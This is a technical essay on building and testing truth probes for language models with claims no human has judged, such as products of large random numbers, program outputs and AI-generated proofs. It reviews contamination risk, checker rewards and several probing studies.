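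People have still given verdicts. OpenAI presented the manuscripts as new results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers a separate set of results, and in it the company's staff "take responsibility" for the correctness of arguments that a model generated. The most extreme case is a problem about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how OpenAI announced a proof in late October but kept all 1,147 pages private. The public verdict therefore came before outside mathematicians could read the argument.

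Where no program has checked the proof, such testimony is weaker than the testimony for the Pythagorean triples theorem. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The withdrawn manuscripts would also make bad test items. The error invalidates their proofs but doesn't show that the theorems are false, so a researcher can't label the theorems true or false.

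Language models learn from text written by both people and machines, and the two are increasingly hard to separate. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. A claim used to test a probe should therefore be one that no human has judged and that has no machine verdict in the training text.

Whether a claim is unjudged depends on when the model's training data ends. A result from October 2026 can be unjudged for an older model but thoroughly discussed in the training data of a newer one. Some of these results may even be more useful than an unjudged claim. In late October, OpenAI released what it says is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. People had long assumed the hypothesis was true, according to Hindustan Times. If the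 disproof holds up, older models learned from text in which educated opinion was wrong, and a probe that follows educated opinion should score the hypothesis as true.

I would not expect a truth probe to do well on such a claim, though.

The older model has no obvious way to determine that the hypothesis is false, and a single claim can't show that a probe does better than chance.

### Trusting the calculator

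Most people would check a claim about an eight-digit product with a calculator and believe the result. One could therefore argue that the human verdict is whatever the calculator shows. On that view, every product already has a human verdict, and the first premise is false for all of them.

Being willing to accept whatever a calculator displays is different from having judged the claim. That willingness is the same for a true claim and a false one, so a feature that represents only the willingness can't distinguish them. To represent what the calculator would display, the model must work out the product, or at least enough of it to tell the two claims apart. A high AUROC would therefore still show that the model had done some of the calculation, but it would leave open whether the probe's direction represents "true" or "what a calculator would show".

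Calculators are sometimes wrong, so researchers can use their errors to separate what is true from what a calculator would lead someone to believe. Many programs store numbers in a standard format (double precision) that cannot exactly represent some whole numbers above $2^{53}$, or about 9.007 × 10¹⁵. The square of 99,999,999 is 9,999,999,800,000,001, but these programs return 9,999,999,800,000,000. Someone who trusted that result would reject the true equation and accept a false one.

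In this example, the last digit reveals the error because 9 × 9 ends in 1. With ten-digit factors, rounding can change about the last four digits, and a researcher could keep only the cases in which the final digit is still correct. A probe for truth should then score the exact product higher than the rounded one, and a probe for the program's output should do the reverse. The test is demanding because the model would have to represent a twenty-digit product accurately enough to distinguish the two.

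Most people who saw both numbers and understood the rounding would accept the exact product. They trust calculators because they believe calculators multiply correctly, so their considered verdict is better described as "whatever a correctly working calculator shows" than as "whatever the calculator shows". For multiplication, though, what a correctly working calculator shows is the same as the truth.

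### Contamination

Contamination means that the claim or its answer occurs in the training data. It might appear in a table, a program's log, or a set of machine-generated exercises. Researchers often can't search a model's training data, but for products of random numbers they can estimate the risk by counting.

There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which gives about 4.05 × 10¹⁵ pairs if the order of the factors doesn't matter. At about 15 tokens per equation, a training corpus of 100 trillion tokens would hold fewer than 7 trillion eight-digit products, or about one in 600 of the pairs, even if it contained nothing else and never repeated one.

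A real corpus consists mostly of other things. Suppose instead that it contains ten million random multiplication equations of a given length. The share of all possible pairs that it covers then falls steeply as the factors get longer:

| Digits in each factor | Possible pairs | Share of pairs in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 405,450 | Nearly all |
| 4 | 40.5 million | About 22% |
| 5 | 4.05 billion | About 0.25% |
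| 8 | 4.05 × 10¹⁵ | About 1 in 400 million |

On these assumptions, the chance that any of 2,000 random pairs of eight-digit numbers appears in the corpus is about 1 in 200,000. If the corpus contained a thousand times as many such equations, the chance would still be only about 1 in 200. Three-digit products are useless for this purpose because the model may have seen nearly all of them.

The estimate works only if the factors are random. People often choose numbers that form patterns, and some of the resulting products are well known, such as 11,111,111 × 11,111,111 = 123,456,787,654,321. A program that generates random numbers can also repeat earlier results, because it starts from a value called a seed and produces the same numbers each time it is given the same seed. A researcher who uses a public script with its default seed might therefore recreate exercises that somebody has already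 used for training.

Practice on other products isn't contamination in this sense. It may teach the model to multiply, which the test requires. Machine-made exercises that mark equations as correct or incorrect are more of a concern, even if none contains a test claim. They could teach the model a feature for "equations that an exercise would mark correct", and this feature would also match the truth on new products.

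Counting is much weaker evidence that no human has judged a theorem, because the interesting theorems are few and people publish them. People also easily overestimate how many are unsettled. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, taken from Thomas Bloom's website. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. A researcher who treated the site's open problems as unjudged claims would have made the same mistake.

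New machine-checked results also become public quickly. Reservoir, an index of Lean software packages, includes a description of a project in which eight human contributors and an unknown number of AI agents produced 2,349 verified proofs in less than two weeks. Anyone collecting training data can copy a public repository like this one. A researcher who wants to reuse theorems as test claims would do better to keep them private or generate new ones for each model.

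### What a checker would accept

With some training methods, a probe might instead track whether an automatic checker would accept an answer. In reinforcement learning with such a checker, a model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes accepted answers more likely. The checker may compare a number with a stored result, run code against tests, or verify a formal proof.

As early as 2022, OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* presented a neural network that learned to prove school competition problems in Lean. In a July 2025 discussion in the Lean community's chat archive, Justin Asher wrote that companies and research groups had generated large amounts of synthetic Lean data and trained models on it, relying on a computer's ability to check whether a Lean statement is well formed. This is one participant's summary and gives no figures, so we can learn little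 from it about how much of this training any particular model has had.

A model trained on rewards from a checker benefits from predicting whether its draft will pass, so it may come to represent "a checker would accept this" alongside, or instead of, "this is true". The two coincide on computed claims, because the researcher's labels come from the same sort of program as the rewards. A perfect AUROC on eight-digit products would therefore be equally good evidence that the probe detects either one.

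If a probe follows a checker's approval, the test would still have ruled out that it follows human verdicts, as it was built to do. But such a probe might not help in the vault, where no program can determine whether the diamond is still there. That depends on whether the model treats a checker's approval as a special case of truth or as something specific to exercises, and testing the probe on products can't show which.

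Imperfect checkers can help show whether a probe tracks truth or acceptance by the checker. A checker that accepts any number within one part in a million of the right answer would accept both 21,866,099,828,887 and 21,866,099,828,884 as the product from the earlier example, though only the first is correct. Many checkers also require a particular format, so the test by von Klinski and colleagues, which compared right answers in the wrong format with wrong answers in the right one, could also be used here. If the checker requires both the right result and the right format, a probe for acceptance should give both kinds of answer low scores, while a probe for truth should score the right results clearly higher.

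Formal proofs provide a subtler case, because Lean checks a formal text and not the English one that a person reads. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

The faulty proof factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model produced a correct proof with the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is therefore true, but the written argument is still wrong.

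Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one point the paper bounds a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean result is weaker, so it doesn't establish the paper's version. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. A successful Lean check therefore gives someone testing a probe a label for the Lean statement, but not for the English sentence until someone confirms that the two mean the same thing.

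A researcher could also use the mismatches to test a probe, by showing the model the false factorisation and the correct one, each as a step towards the same true theorem, and comparing the probe's scores. A probe for truth should score the false step lower. A probe for whether a checker would accept the final theorem should score both about the same, since the theorem has a valid Lean proof either way. A person could check this polynomial at a glance, so the test can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what a person would judge, but longer polynomials would be harder to judge.

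It may be more practical to compare two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. If a probe already ranks unjudged products correctly in the earlier version, rewards from a checker can't explain that result. The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier version's ordinary training may have included program logs and marked exercises. The later version may also be better at arithmetic, which alone could raise the AUROC.

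## Arithmetic claims

A program can easily generate a true arithmetic claim by multiplying two random numbers and printing the equation, for example "7,438 × 2,961 = 22,023,918". This example uses short factors for readability. A real test needs longer ones, since a training corpus may well contain a fair share of all products of two four-digit numbers.

False claims are harder to make because the program has to print a wrong product, and a person or the model can expose most wrong products with a few seconds of arithmetic.

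### Quick checks and errors that pass them

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors. Here 8 × 1 = 8, so the product must end in 8. Similarly, 38 × 61 = 2,318, so the product must end in 18 and leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Rounding the factors to 7,400 and 3,000 gives an estimate of 22.2 million.

The check called casting out nines works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The digits of 2,961 add up to 18, so 2,961 is divisible by 9, and the product must be too. A similar check for 11 alternately adds and subtracts the digits, starting from the right. Both factors give 2, so the product must leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11.

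The table shows some false results for the same multiplication, each with a check that catches it.

| Stated result | How it was made | A check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 22,023,919 | Add 1 | Last digit |
| 22,023,718 | Change one digit | Remainder on division by 9 |
| 22,032,918 | Swap two neighbouring digits | Remainder on division by 11 |
| 22,025,898 | Add 1,980 | Last two digits |
| 22,033,818 | Add 9,900 | Remainder on division by 7 |

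The smallest number divisible by 4, 9, 10 and 11 is 1,980. Adding it to the product keeps the last digit and the remainders after division by 4, 9 and 11, and changes the product by only about one part in 11,000. Most people's quick checks would miss this error, but it changes the last two digits from 18 to 98, so anyone who multiplies 38 by 61 will notice. Adding 9,900 instead keeps the last two digits as well as the remainders.

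Swapping two digits that have exactly one digit between them also produces such an error, which is always a multiple of 99. Swapping the 3 and the 1 in the correct product gives 22,021,938, which is 1,980 too small. The true and false results then contain the same digits, so their surface forms match even more closely.

A language model may use checks that few people would. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found individual neurons in Llama-3-8B that respond to a number's remainder when divided by certain numbers, including 7 and 13. To guard against such checks, a researcher could use an error that preserves the product's last two digits and its remainder when divided by every number up to 15. The smallest such error is 1,801,800. That is about 8% of the product in the example, so a rough estimate would catch it. For two eight-digit factors, it is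 less than one part in 50 million. Longer factors make it easier to build a good false claim, but they also make the model less likely to get the right answer.

The true and false claims in a matched pair should have the same factors. A researcher can then also count how often the probe scores the true claim above the false one, which removes any effect of the factors on the score. The program should add the error in half the pairs and subtract it in the other half. If it always adds the error, the false result is always larger, and a probe that responds only to the size of the stated result will sort every pair correctly or every pair incorrectly.

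### Comparisons between number words

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark used number statements that required no calculation, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." The statements had the form "x is larger than y" or "x is smaller than y", with numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. Marks and Tegmark avoided small numbers because LLaMA-13B represents size on an uneven scale, with a bigger gap between one and ten than between fifty and sixty.

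In LLaMA-2-13B, the true "larger" statements lay on one side of the false ones, and the true "smaller" statements lay on the opposite side. A probe trained on only one kind could have picked up something like "the first number is bigger", which goes with truth in the "larger" dataset and with falsehood in the "smaller" one. In the 70B version, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction. The smallest version, 7B, mostly grouped the statements by their words, such as whether they contained "eighty".

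Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on both kinds of comparison together and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Every probing method they used was more than 95% accurate on the 13B and 70B models. This is striking because the two topics have almost nothing in common apart from truth and falsehood.

They also added the learned direction to the model's hidden states while it read false translations, and measured how far its answer moved towards TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated the false statements like true ones. Directions found by subtracting averages on the comparisons scored 0.66 in the 70B model but 0.26 in the 13B model. A direction trained to separate likely from unlikely text scored 0.68 and 0.70, so an effect on the answer isn't good evidence that a direction represents truth. The transfer to Spanish words is more informative.

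Anyone who can count can judge these comparisons, so the transfer doesn't show whether the probe tracks truth or what people would judge to be true. But it makes it more plausible that one direction could work for both numerical claims and ordinary facts.

### Calculations with numbers under 100

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) included real calculations and varied the number of steps each required. They used six kinds of statement about cities and three kinds of equation.

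| Task | Content of the statements |
|---|---|
| F0 | One fact: "The city of Paris is in France." |
| F1 | One negated fact: "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| F2 | Two city facts joined by "and" |
| F3 | How many of two listed cities are in a country |
| F4 | How many of five listed cities are in a country |
| F5 | How many of six listed cities are in each of two countries |
| A1 | One operation: 37 + 15 = 52 |
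| A2 | Two operations: (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations: (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The equations use addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with whole numbers under 100. Poulis and colleagues tested two Llama models and two Gemma models, each with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a separate linear probe at every layer on the hidden state at the final full stop. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

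Probes detected the truth of arithmetic claims much later in the network than the truth of simple facts. Probes for F0 to F3 ranked new statements of the same kind almost perfectly from early to middle layers. The A1 probe's AUROC was still about 0.65 at layer 12, and the probes for longer equations and for counting among five or six cities also improved late.

However, a good score in an early layer can be misleading. The F0 probe was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it ranked the negated statements in F1 almost exactly backwards. It worked on both F0 and F1 only from the middle layers onwards. A researcher who picked the earliest layer with a near-perfect score on city facts would therefore have chosen a probe that fails on negated statements and would have little chance of working on multiplication.

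At layer 25, the A1 probe transferred well to city facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0, F1 and F2, but the A2 probe transferred only weakly. Adding steps also hurt transfer within arithmetic. The A1 probe did well on new equations with one operation, worse on those with two and worse still on those with three. The A2 probe's AUROC stayed below 0.65 on equations with three operations.

The counting results suggest that a probe can fail to transfer even when the model has the relevant information. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 itself reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained some information about whether the F4 statements were true, but the F3 direction missed most of it. Poulis and colleagues found that the drop already appears with a list of three cities. With two cities, the model can check each one separately and doesn't need to count.

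It is harder to tell why the probes did badly on arithmetic. The models may have failed to work out the longer equations, but Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' answers. They also acknowledge that the length of the text could have affected the scores. The 0.96 is for transfer from arithmetic to facts, but testing a truth probe on unjudged claims requires transfer from facts to arithmetic. Success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other.

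Truth also accounts for very little of the variation between hidden states in arithmetic. At layer 25, the truth direction captured 17% of the variation for F0 but only 1% for A1 and 0.5% for A3. A supervised probe can still find a direction that captures so little variation, but methods without labels may have more trouble because they depend on truth standing out from everything else in the text.

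### Asking the model to assess the statement

Poulis and colleagues repeated the experiments with the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. This changed the probes considerably. For the simple city facts, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the ones learned without the added text.

General instructions to assess the statement improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. With any of three such instructions, the A1 probe's average AUROC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the A2 probe's rose to 0.96. The A3 probe also improved, except with "Is the following correct?", where its AUROC was only 0.59 even on new A3 equations. Since the test set had 300 equations, 0.59 is probably slightly better than chance. In the Gemma models, the instructions mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts, so the benefit for arithmetic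 may be specific to the Llama models.

In controls run by Poulis and colleagues, replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Replacing the question with a meaningless sentence, while keeping "Answer:" at the end, changed the directions somewhat but didn't improve transfer in the same way. When they kept the question and removed "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those learned without any instruction.

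The last control suggests that a probe placed after "Answer:" may simply read the model's own answer. That answer would look the same for cities and sums, which could explain the better transfer.

### What the last digit gives away

None of these equations is an unjudged claim. Anyone can check 37 + 15 in a few seconds, and there are only 9,801 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 99, so a model has very likely seen most of the one-step sums and products in training. We can learn from these results how a model represents arithmetic truth, but not whether a probe tracks truth or human judgment.

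The equations also fail the quick-check test. To make a false equation, Poulis and colleagues added or subtracted a random whole number from 1 to 10, so that the wrong answer wouldn't be obvious. The following calculation isn't in their paper. Of the 20 possible errors, only −10 and 10 leave the last digit unchanged. For sums and products, a checker that uses only last digits would catch the other 18 and accept every true equation. With equal numbers of true and false equations, it would be right 95% of the time, and its AUROC would also be 0.95.

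For products, the parity of the result alone is a cue to whether the claim is true. About three quarters of the products of two random numbers are even, because one even factor is enough. The random error makes the false results even only half of the time. A probe that scored every even result higher would reach an AUROC of about 0.62 on the multiplications without using the factors.

So a high AUROC on A1 doesn't show that the model calculated the whole result. Nor is it evidence that the model didn't, and with numbers this small it probably did. The quick-check problem limits conclusions about the calculation more than conclusions about the probe. A direction that represented only "the last digits match" should not separate true from false statements about Paris and Dortmund, yet the A1 probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.96. The model might use a quick check to classify an equation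 as right or wrong and then represent that classification along the same direction that it uses for facts.

The last-digit check works for any chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications, since one can keep only the last digit at each step. If Llama-3.1-8B had done this and recorded the outcome in a form that a linear probe could read, the A3 probes should have done well on equations without division. They didn't, so these models apparently fail to track even a single digit reliably through three steps, or at least don't record the outcome in a form the probes can read.

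The experiment would be simple to repeat with better false equations. For results under 200, an error of 1,980 would be far too large, but errors of 10 or 20 would at least preserve the last digit. Only longer numbers allow false results that pass all the checks.

Other probe studies of arithmetic have also used fairly small numbers or measured something else. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses sums of three-digit numbers. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains linear probes on multiplication to detect whether the model follows the long multiplication it writes out or recalls the answer directly. Neither tests whether a truth probe trained on ordinary facts can distinguish correct from incorrect products of large random numbers.

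### Getting part of a product right

Quick checks probably matter in practice, because there is considerable evidence that models work out parts of a result separately. If a model computed either the whole product or none of it, a false claim with the wrong last digit would be as good as any other false claim.

Nikankin and colleagues studied calculations such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, with numbers up to 300. They looked for the neurons that affected the answer most and recorded which calculations activated each one. In Llama-3-8B, one neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two identical numbers. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of the results that fit its pattern, and the correct result gets the largest combined boost.

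Suppose that the model has computed only that the result of 226 − 68 lies between 150 and 180 and ends in 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178. A neuron for remainders on division by 3 would be enough to identify 158.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the calculations that fit it dropped by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Other patterns still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. They call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". The models they studied store several digits in one token, and they note that a model that reads each digit separately might work differently.

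A few such patterns can determine a three-digit number, but they leave many candidates for a longer one. Suppose a model can infer that 7,438 × 2,961 lies between 22.0 and 22.1 million, ends in 8 and is divisible by 9. About 1,100 numbers meet all three conditions, including the false result 22,025,898.

Models also seem to handle the digits of a result separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and could change one digit of the model's answer by intervening on that digit's group. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that models trained to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit learn the digits of the answer partly independently.

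The digits differ greatly in difficulty. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) sets out the calculation for each one. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Then digit $c_k$ of the product is

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

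Here $s_k$ is the sum of all single-digit products that belong in column $k$, $r_k$ is what that column carries over to the next, and $r_{-1} = 0$. For 7,438 × 2,961, the columns are as follows:

| Column | Single-digit products | Their sum | Carried in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Tens | 2 | 51 | 0 | 51 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 | 94 | 5 | 99 | 9 |
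| Thousands | 4 | 74 | 9 | 83 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | 3 | 84 | 8 | 92 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | 2 | 71 | 9 | 80 | 0 |
| Millions and above | 1 | 14 | 8 | 22 | 22 |

Computing the units digit takes one single-digit product. The thousands digit takes ten, because carries from every column to its right can affect it. The leading digits depend on all sixteen products, but a rough estimate usually gets them right, as 7,400 × 3,000 does here. The middle digits have no such shortcut.

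Training results match this pattern. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on products of three- to five-digit numbers. Both models then got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but the middle digits only about 10% of the time, which is what guessing would give.

Models without this special training may not get the last digit right, though. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral, which are now old models. For products of two five-digit numbers, Llama-2-13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 but the correct last digit only 0.13. They suspect that the model rounds the factors, which gives the first digit without a full multiplication.

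The model writes the last digit after all the others, so its earlier mistakes may have made that digit harder to get right. When Gambardella and colleagues supplied the correct earlier digits, the probability of the correct last digit rose to 0.43. They suggest that the model may register internally that its earlier digits are wrong. That would be encouraging for truth probes, but there is a simpler explanation for at least some of the difference. In the example they examine closely, 592 × 392, the model's most likely choice at the sixth digit was to end the number, so part of its error was about how long the answer should be. The averages also cover only ten problems for each combination of lengths.

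Whether a model encodes the last digit therefore depends on the model and its training. But models seem to get the middle digits wrong most consistently, and a false result that passes the quick checks differs from the correct one in those digits. In the example, adding 1,980 changes the tens, hundreds and thousands. So the matched pairs needed to rule out partial knowledge are also the pairs on which a model is most likely to have too little information.

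It makes sense to test false claims of increasing difficulty for the same factors. One set could give products of the wrong size, another products with the wrong last digit, and a third wrong products that pass all the checks. If a probe scores 0.95 on the second set and 0.5 on the third, the model has probably only compared last digits. A high score on the third set would be much stronger evidence that the model computed the product.

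How the numbers are printed may also matter. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) compares two versions of a very small model trained to multiply. The version with a space between the digits got 89% of products completely right, while the version without spaces got only 1% and never became reliable on the middle columns. A large general-purpose model may not respond to spacing the same way, but a researcher could try both formats before concluding that a model can't multiply, as long as true and false claims use the same format.

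Addition is easier because each column contains only two digits and a carry of at most 1. But a model can represent some features of a sum without being able to add. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses a linear probe to look in the hidden states for the last digit of a sum, which is its remainder after division by 10. Exact accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers, even with better representations of such remainders.

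### Calculating a result and checking a stated one

In most of these studies, the model completes a calculation. A truth probe works only if the model, given a finished equation, represents whether it is correct. Burns worried that this might not happen automatically.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found that his worry was justified for four small models (up to 3.8 billion parameters). They used short word problems with solutions that add two single-digit numbers in an equation and then restate the answer in a sentence. If the equation was 5 + 8 = 16 but the sentence stated that Jane has 13 apples, most of the models usually noticed the error. If both gave 16, they mostly missed it. Qwen-2.5-1.5B handled only about 12% of such cases correctly, although all four models always gave the right result when asked to complete the sum.

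The models were mainly comparing the two stated numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this comparison to attention heads in the middle layers, which move information between tokens. The correct sum became readable only in higher layers, after the comparison. When the researchers copied a hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B into layer 1, the model detected most of the errors it had missed.

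The timing could also explain why Poulis and colleagues found arithmetic truth only in late layers. Nikankin and colleagues could read the correct answer at the equals sign in Llama-3-8B only from layer 16 onwards. Each layer can use other tokens' hidden states only from the layers below it, so any comparison of that answer with the stated result has to happen in a later layer. This is consistent with the A1 probe being weak at layer 12 and transferring well at layer 25 in a closely related model with the same number of layers.

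If that is right, long products pose another problem, because the more layers a model needs to work out the product, the fewer are left to compare it with the stated one. A model might then complete "7,438 × 2,961 =" correctly but, when given the finished equation, show no sign at the full stop of whether the stated product is right.

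## Program outputs, game positions and combinatorial facts

Products of large numbers are the simplest claims to make that no human has judged, but they test only multiplication. A researcher could also use claims about what a short program prints, who wins a chess endgame, or whether a twelve-digit number is prime. A probe that ranks all of these claims correctly would be more convincing than one that works only on products, because it is hard to think of a superficial cue that they all share. But each kind of claim has its own superficial cues, and some are harder to remove than a wrong last digit.

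### What a program prints

Consider this short Python program:

```
x = 17
for i in range(5):
    x = (x * x + i) % 101
print(x)
```

Here `%` gives the remainder after division, and `i` runs from 0 to 4. The value of `x` changes as follows:

| i | x before the step | x · x + i | x after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 289 | 87 |
| 1 | 87 | 7,570 | 96 |
| 2 | 96 | 9,218 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 732 | 25 |
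| 4 | 25 | 629 | 23 |

The claim "This program prints 23" is therefore true, and running the program confirms it. The program has to stop and give the same output every time, so it can't use random numbers or the current time. A person could work through these five steps in a few minutes, but fifty steps with a six-digit divisor would take them hours. A computer would still finish almost instantly.

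A random number makes a poor false claim because the program may be unable to print it. "This program prints 150" is obviously false, since a remainder on division by 101 is at most 100. The last step squares a number and adds 4. Squares leave only 51 different remainders when divided by 101, so 50 of the 100 wrong numbers from 0 to 100 could never come out of that step.

A better false value is 25, the result one step earlier. It has the right size, and the last step can produce it (18 × 18 + 4 = 328, which leaves a remainder of 25). To tell 23 from 25, a model has to carry out every step and stop at the right one.

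The program with `range(4)` instead of `range(5)` really does print 25, so two programs and two numbers make four claims:

| Program | "prints 23" | "prints 25" |
|---|---|---|
| With `range(5)` | True | False |
| With `range(4)` | False | True |

Each program and each number occurs once in a true claim and once in a false one. A probe that responds only to the program, or only to the number, gives the true and false claims the same average score.

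Most probe studies of running programs try to read a value, which is slightly different from testing whether a claim is true. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) trained probes to predict a program's intermediate state while a model was writing the program. The labels came from running the unfinished program on five inputs.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested 16 models on six kinds of short Python program, each with a single-digit answer. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict that digit from the hidden state just before the model answers. At the best layer, the probes averaged 80% accuracy across all models and program types, with 94% on programs that pass a value along but only 63% on nested function calls. Some digits were more common than others, so guessing could do better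 than 10%, though it would hardly come near 80%.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's output became much less reliable as the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four. In 25% of two-step programs and 48% of four-step programs, some layer held the right digit in a usable form but the model still answered wrongly. Some of these cases are probably luck, because one correct layer out of 28 is enough to count. Chen and colleagues say that their main findings hold when they require two or three correct layers in a row.

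Such a result doesn't show that the answer is missing from the model's output, either. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave a small model lists that paired names with tasks and asked for one of the tasks. They trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the model's scores for all the candidate answers. When the fully trained model chose the wrong task, the hidden-state decoder had no detectable advantage over the decoder trained on the scores.

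Some program values are hard to read from a model's activations. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) placed linear probes at the end of each line of code. At the best layer, the probes recovered the right value for only 31% of assigned variables and the complete program state in 9% of cases. The paper suggests that the model tracks only the variables it needs for the final answer. If so, a claim about a variable that the program never uses again would be a poor test, because the model would not need to compute its value.

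A digit probe has a separate set of weights for each digit, so it can detect that the answer is 3. A truth probe has to use one set of weights to detect whether the answer matches the number in the claim, whatever that number is. Even a perfect digit probe would not show that the model makes this comparison, because, as with sums, the model might compute the output without making it.

Collections of output-prediction tasks already exist. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) names CRUXEval, a set of short functions with known outputs, as its main precedent, and mentions an extension of it to 19 programming languages. Because the outputs are public, a researcher would do better to copy the format but generate new programs.

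### Whether a program is correct

The claim "This program is correct" is much harder to settle than a claim about its output on one input, because a correct program has to handle every input it might receive. For example, a function might look for the largest number in a list by starting from 0 and replacing it whenever it meets a larger number. This function passes any test in which the list contains a positive number, but given −3 and −7, it returns 0 instead of −3. If the test suite has no list of only negative numbers, the function will be wrongly labeled "correct" when all the tests have shown is that it passes them.

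Campos, Klassert and Ulges used labels of this kind in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026). They had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs for each problem, and ran the programs against the problem's tests. They asked each model whether its own programs were correct, and trained a linear probe on the model's hidden state just before it answered yes or no.

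On new problems in the programming language it was trained on, the probe for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of 0.88. When Campos and colleagues trained it on one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on another, the AUROC fell to 0.79. For gpt-oss the drop was larger, from 0.86 to 0.69. The probability that the model would answer yes had lower AUROCs within the same language, 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.70 for gpt-oss, but they barely fell when the language changed.

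An AUROC of 0.79 still looks respectable. But it pools programs written for different problems, so a probe can earn it by recognising which problems are hard. Suppose nine out of ten programs pass for an easy problem, and one out of ten for a hard problem. A probe gives 0.9 to every program for the easy problem and 0.1 to every program for the hard one, whatever the programs contain. There are 100 ways to pair a passing program with a failing one. The probe ranks 81 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so

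$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{81 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 18}{100} = 0.90$$

Within either problem, every pair is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

In practice, a pooled AUROC hardly depends on comparisons between programs for the same problem. One of the Python test sets for Qwen3-Coder contains 1,423 programs for 178 problems, and about 42% of them pass. That gives roughly 490,000 pairs of one passing and one failing program. Ten programs for the same problem can form at most 25 such pairs, so all 178 problems together contribute at most 4,450, less than 1% of the total.

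Campos and colleagues therefore also report a within-problem AUROC, which uses only pairs of programs for the same problem. After a change of language, it was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method they compared and both models. In a separate comparison in the same paper, it was 0.54 for the Qwen3-Coder probe.

They also trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the problem description, before the model wrote any code. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe's pooled AUROC was 0.891, about the same as the 0.886 for the probe with access to the finished program. Its within-problem AUROC was only 0.514, so nearly all of the pooled score for this model comes from the problem.

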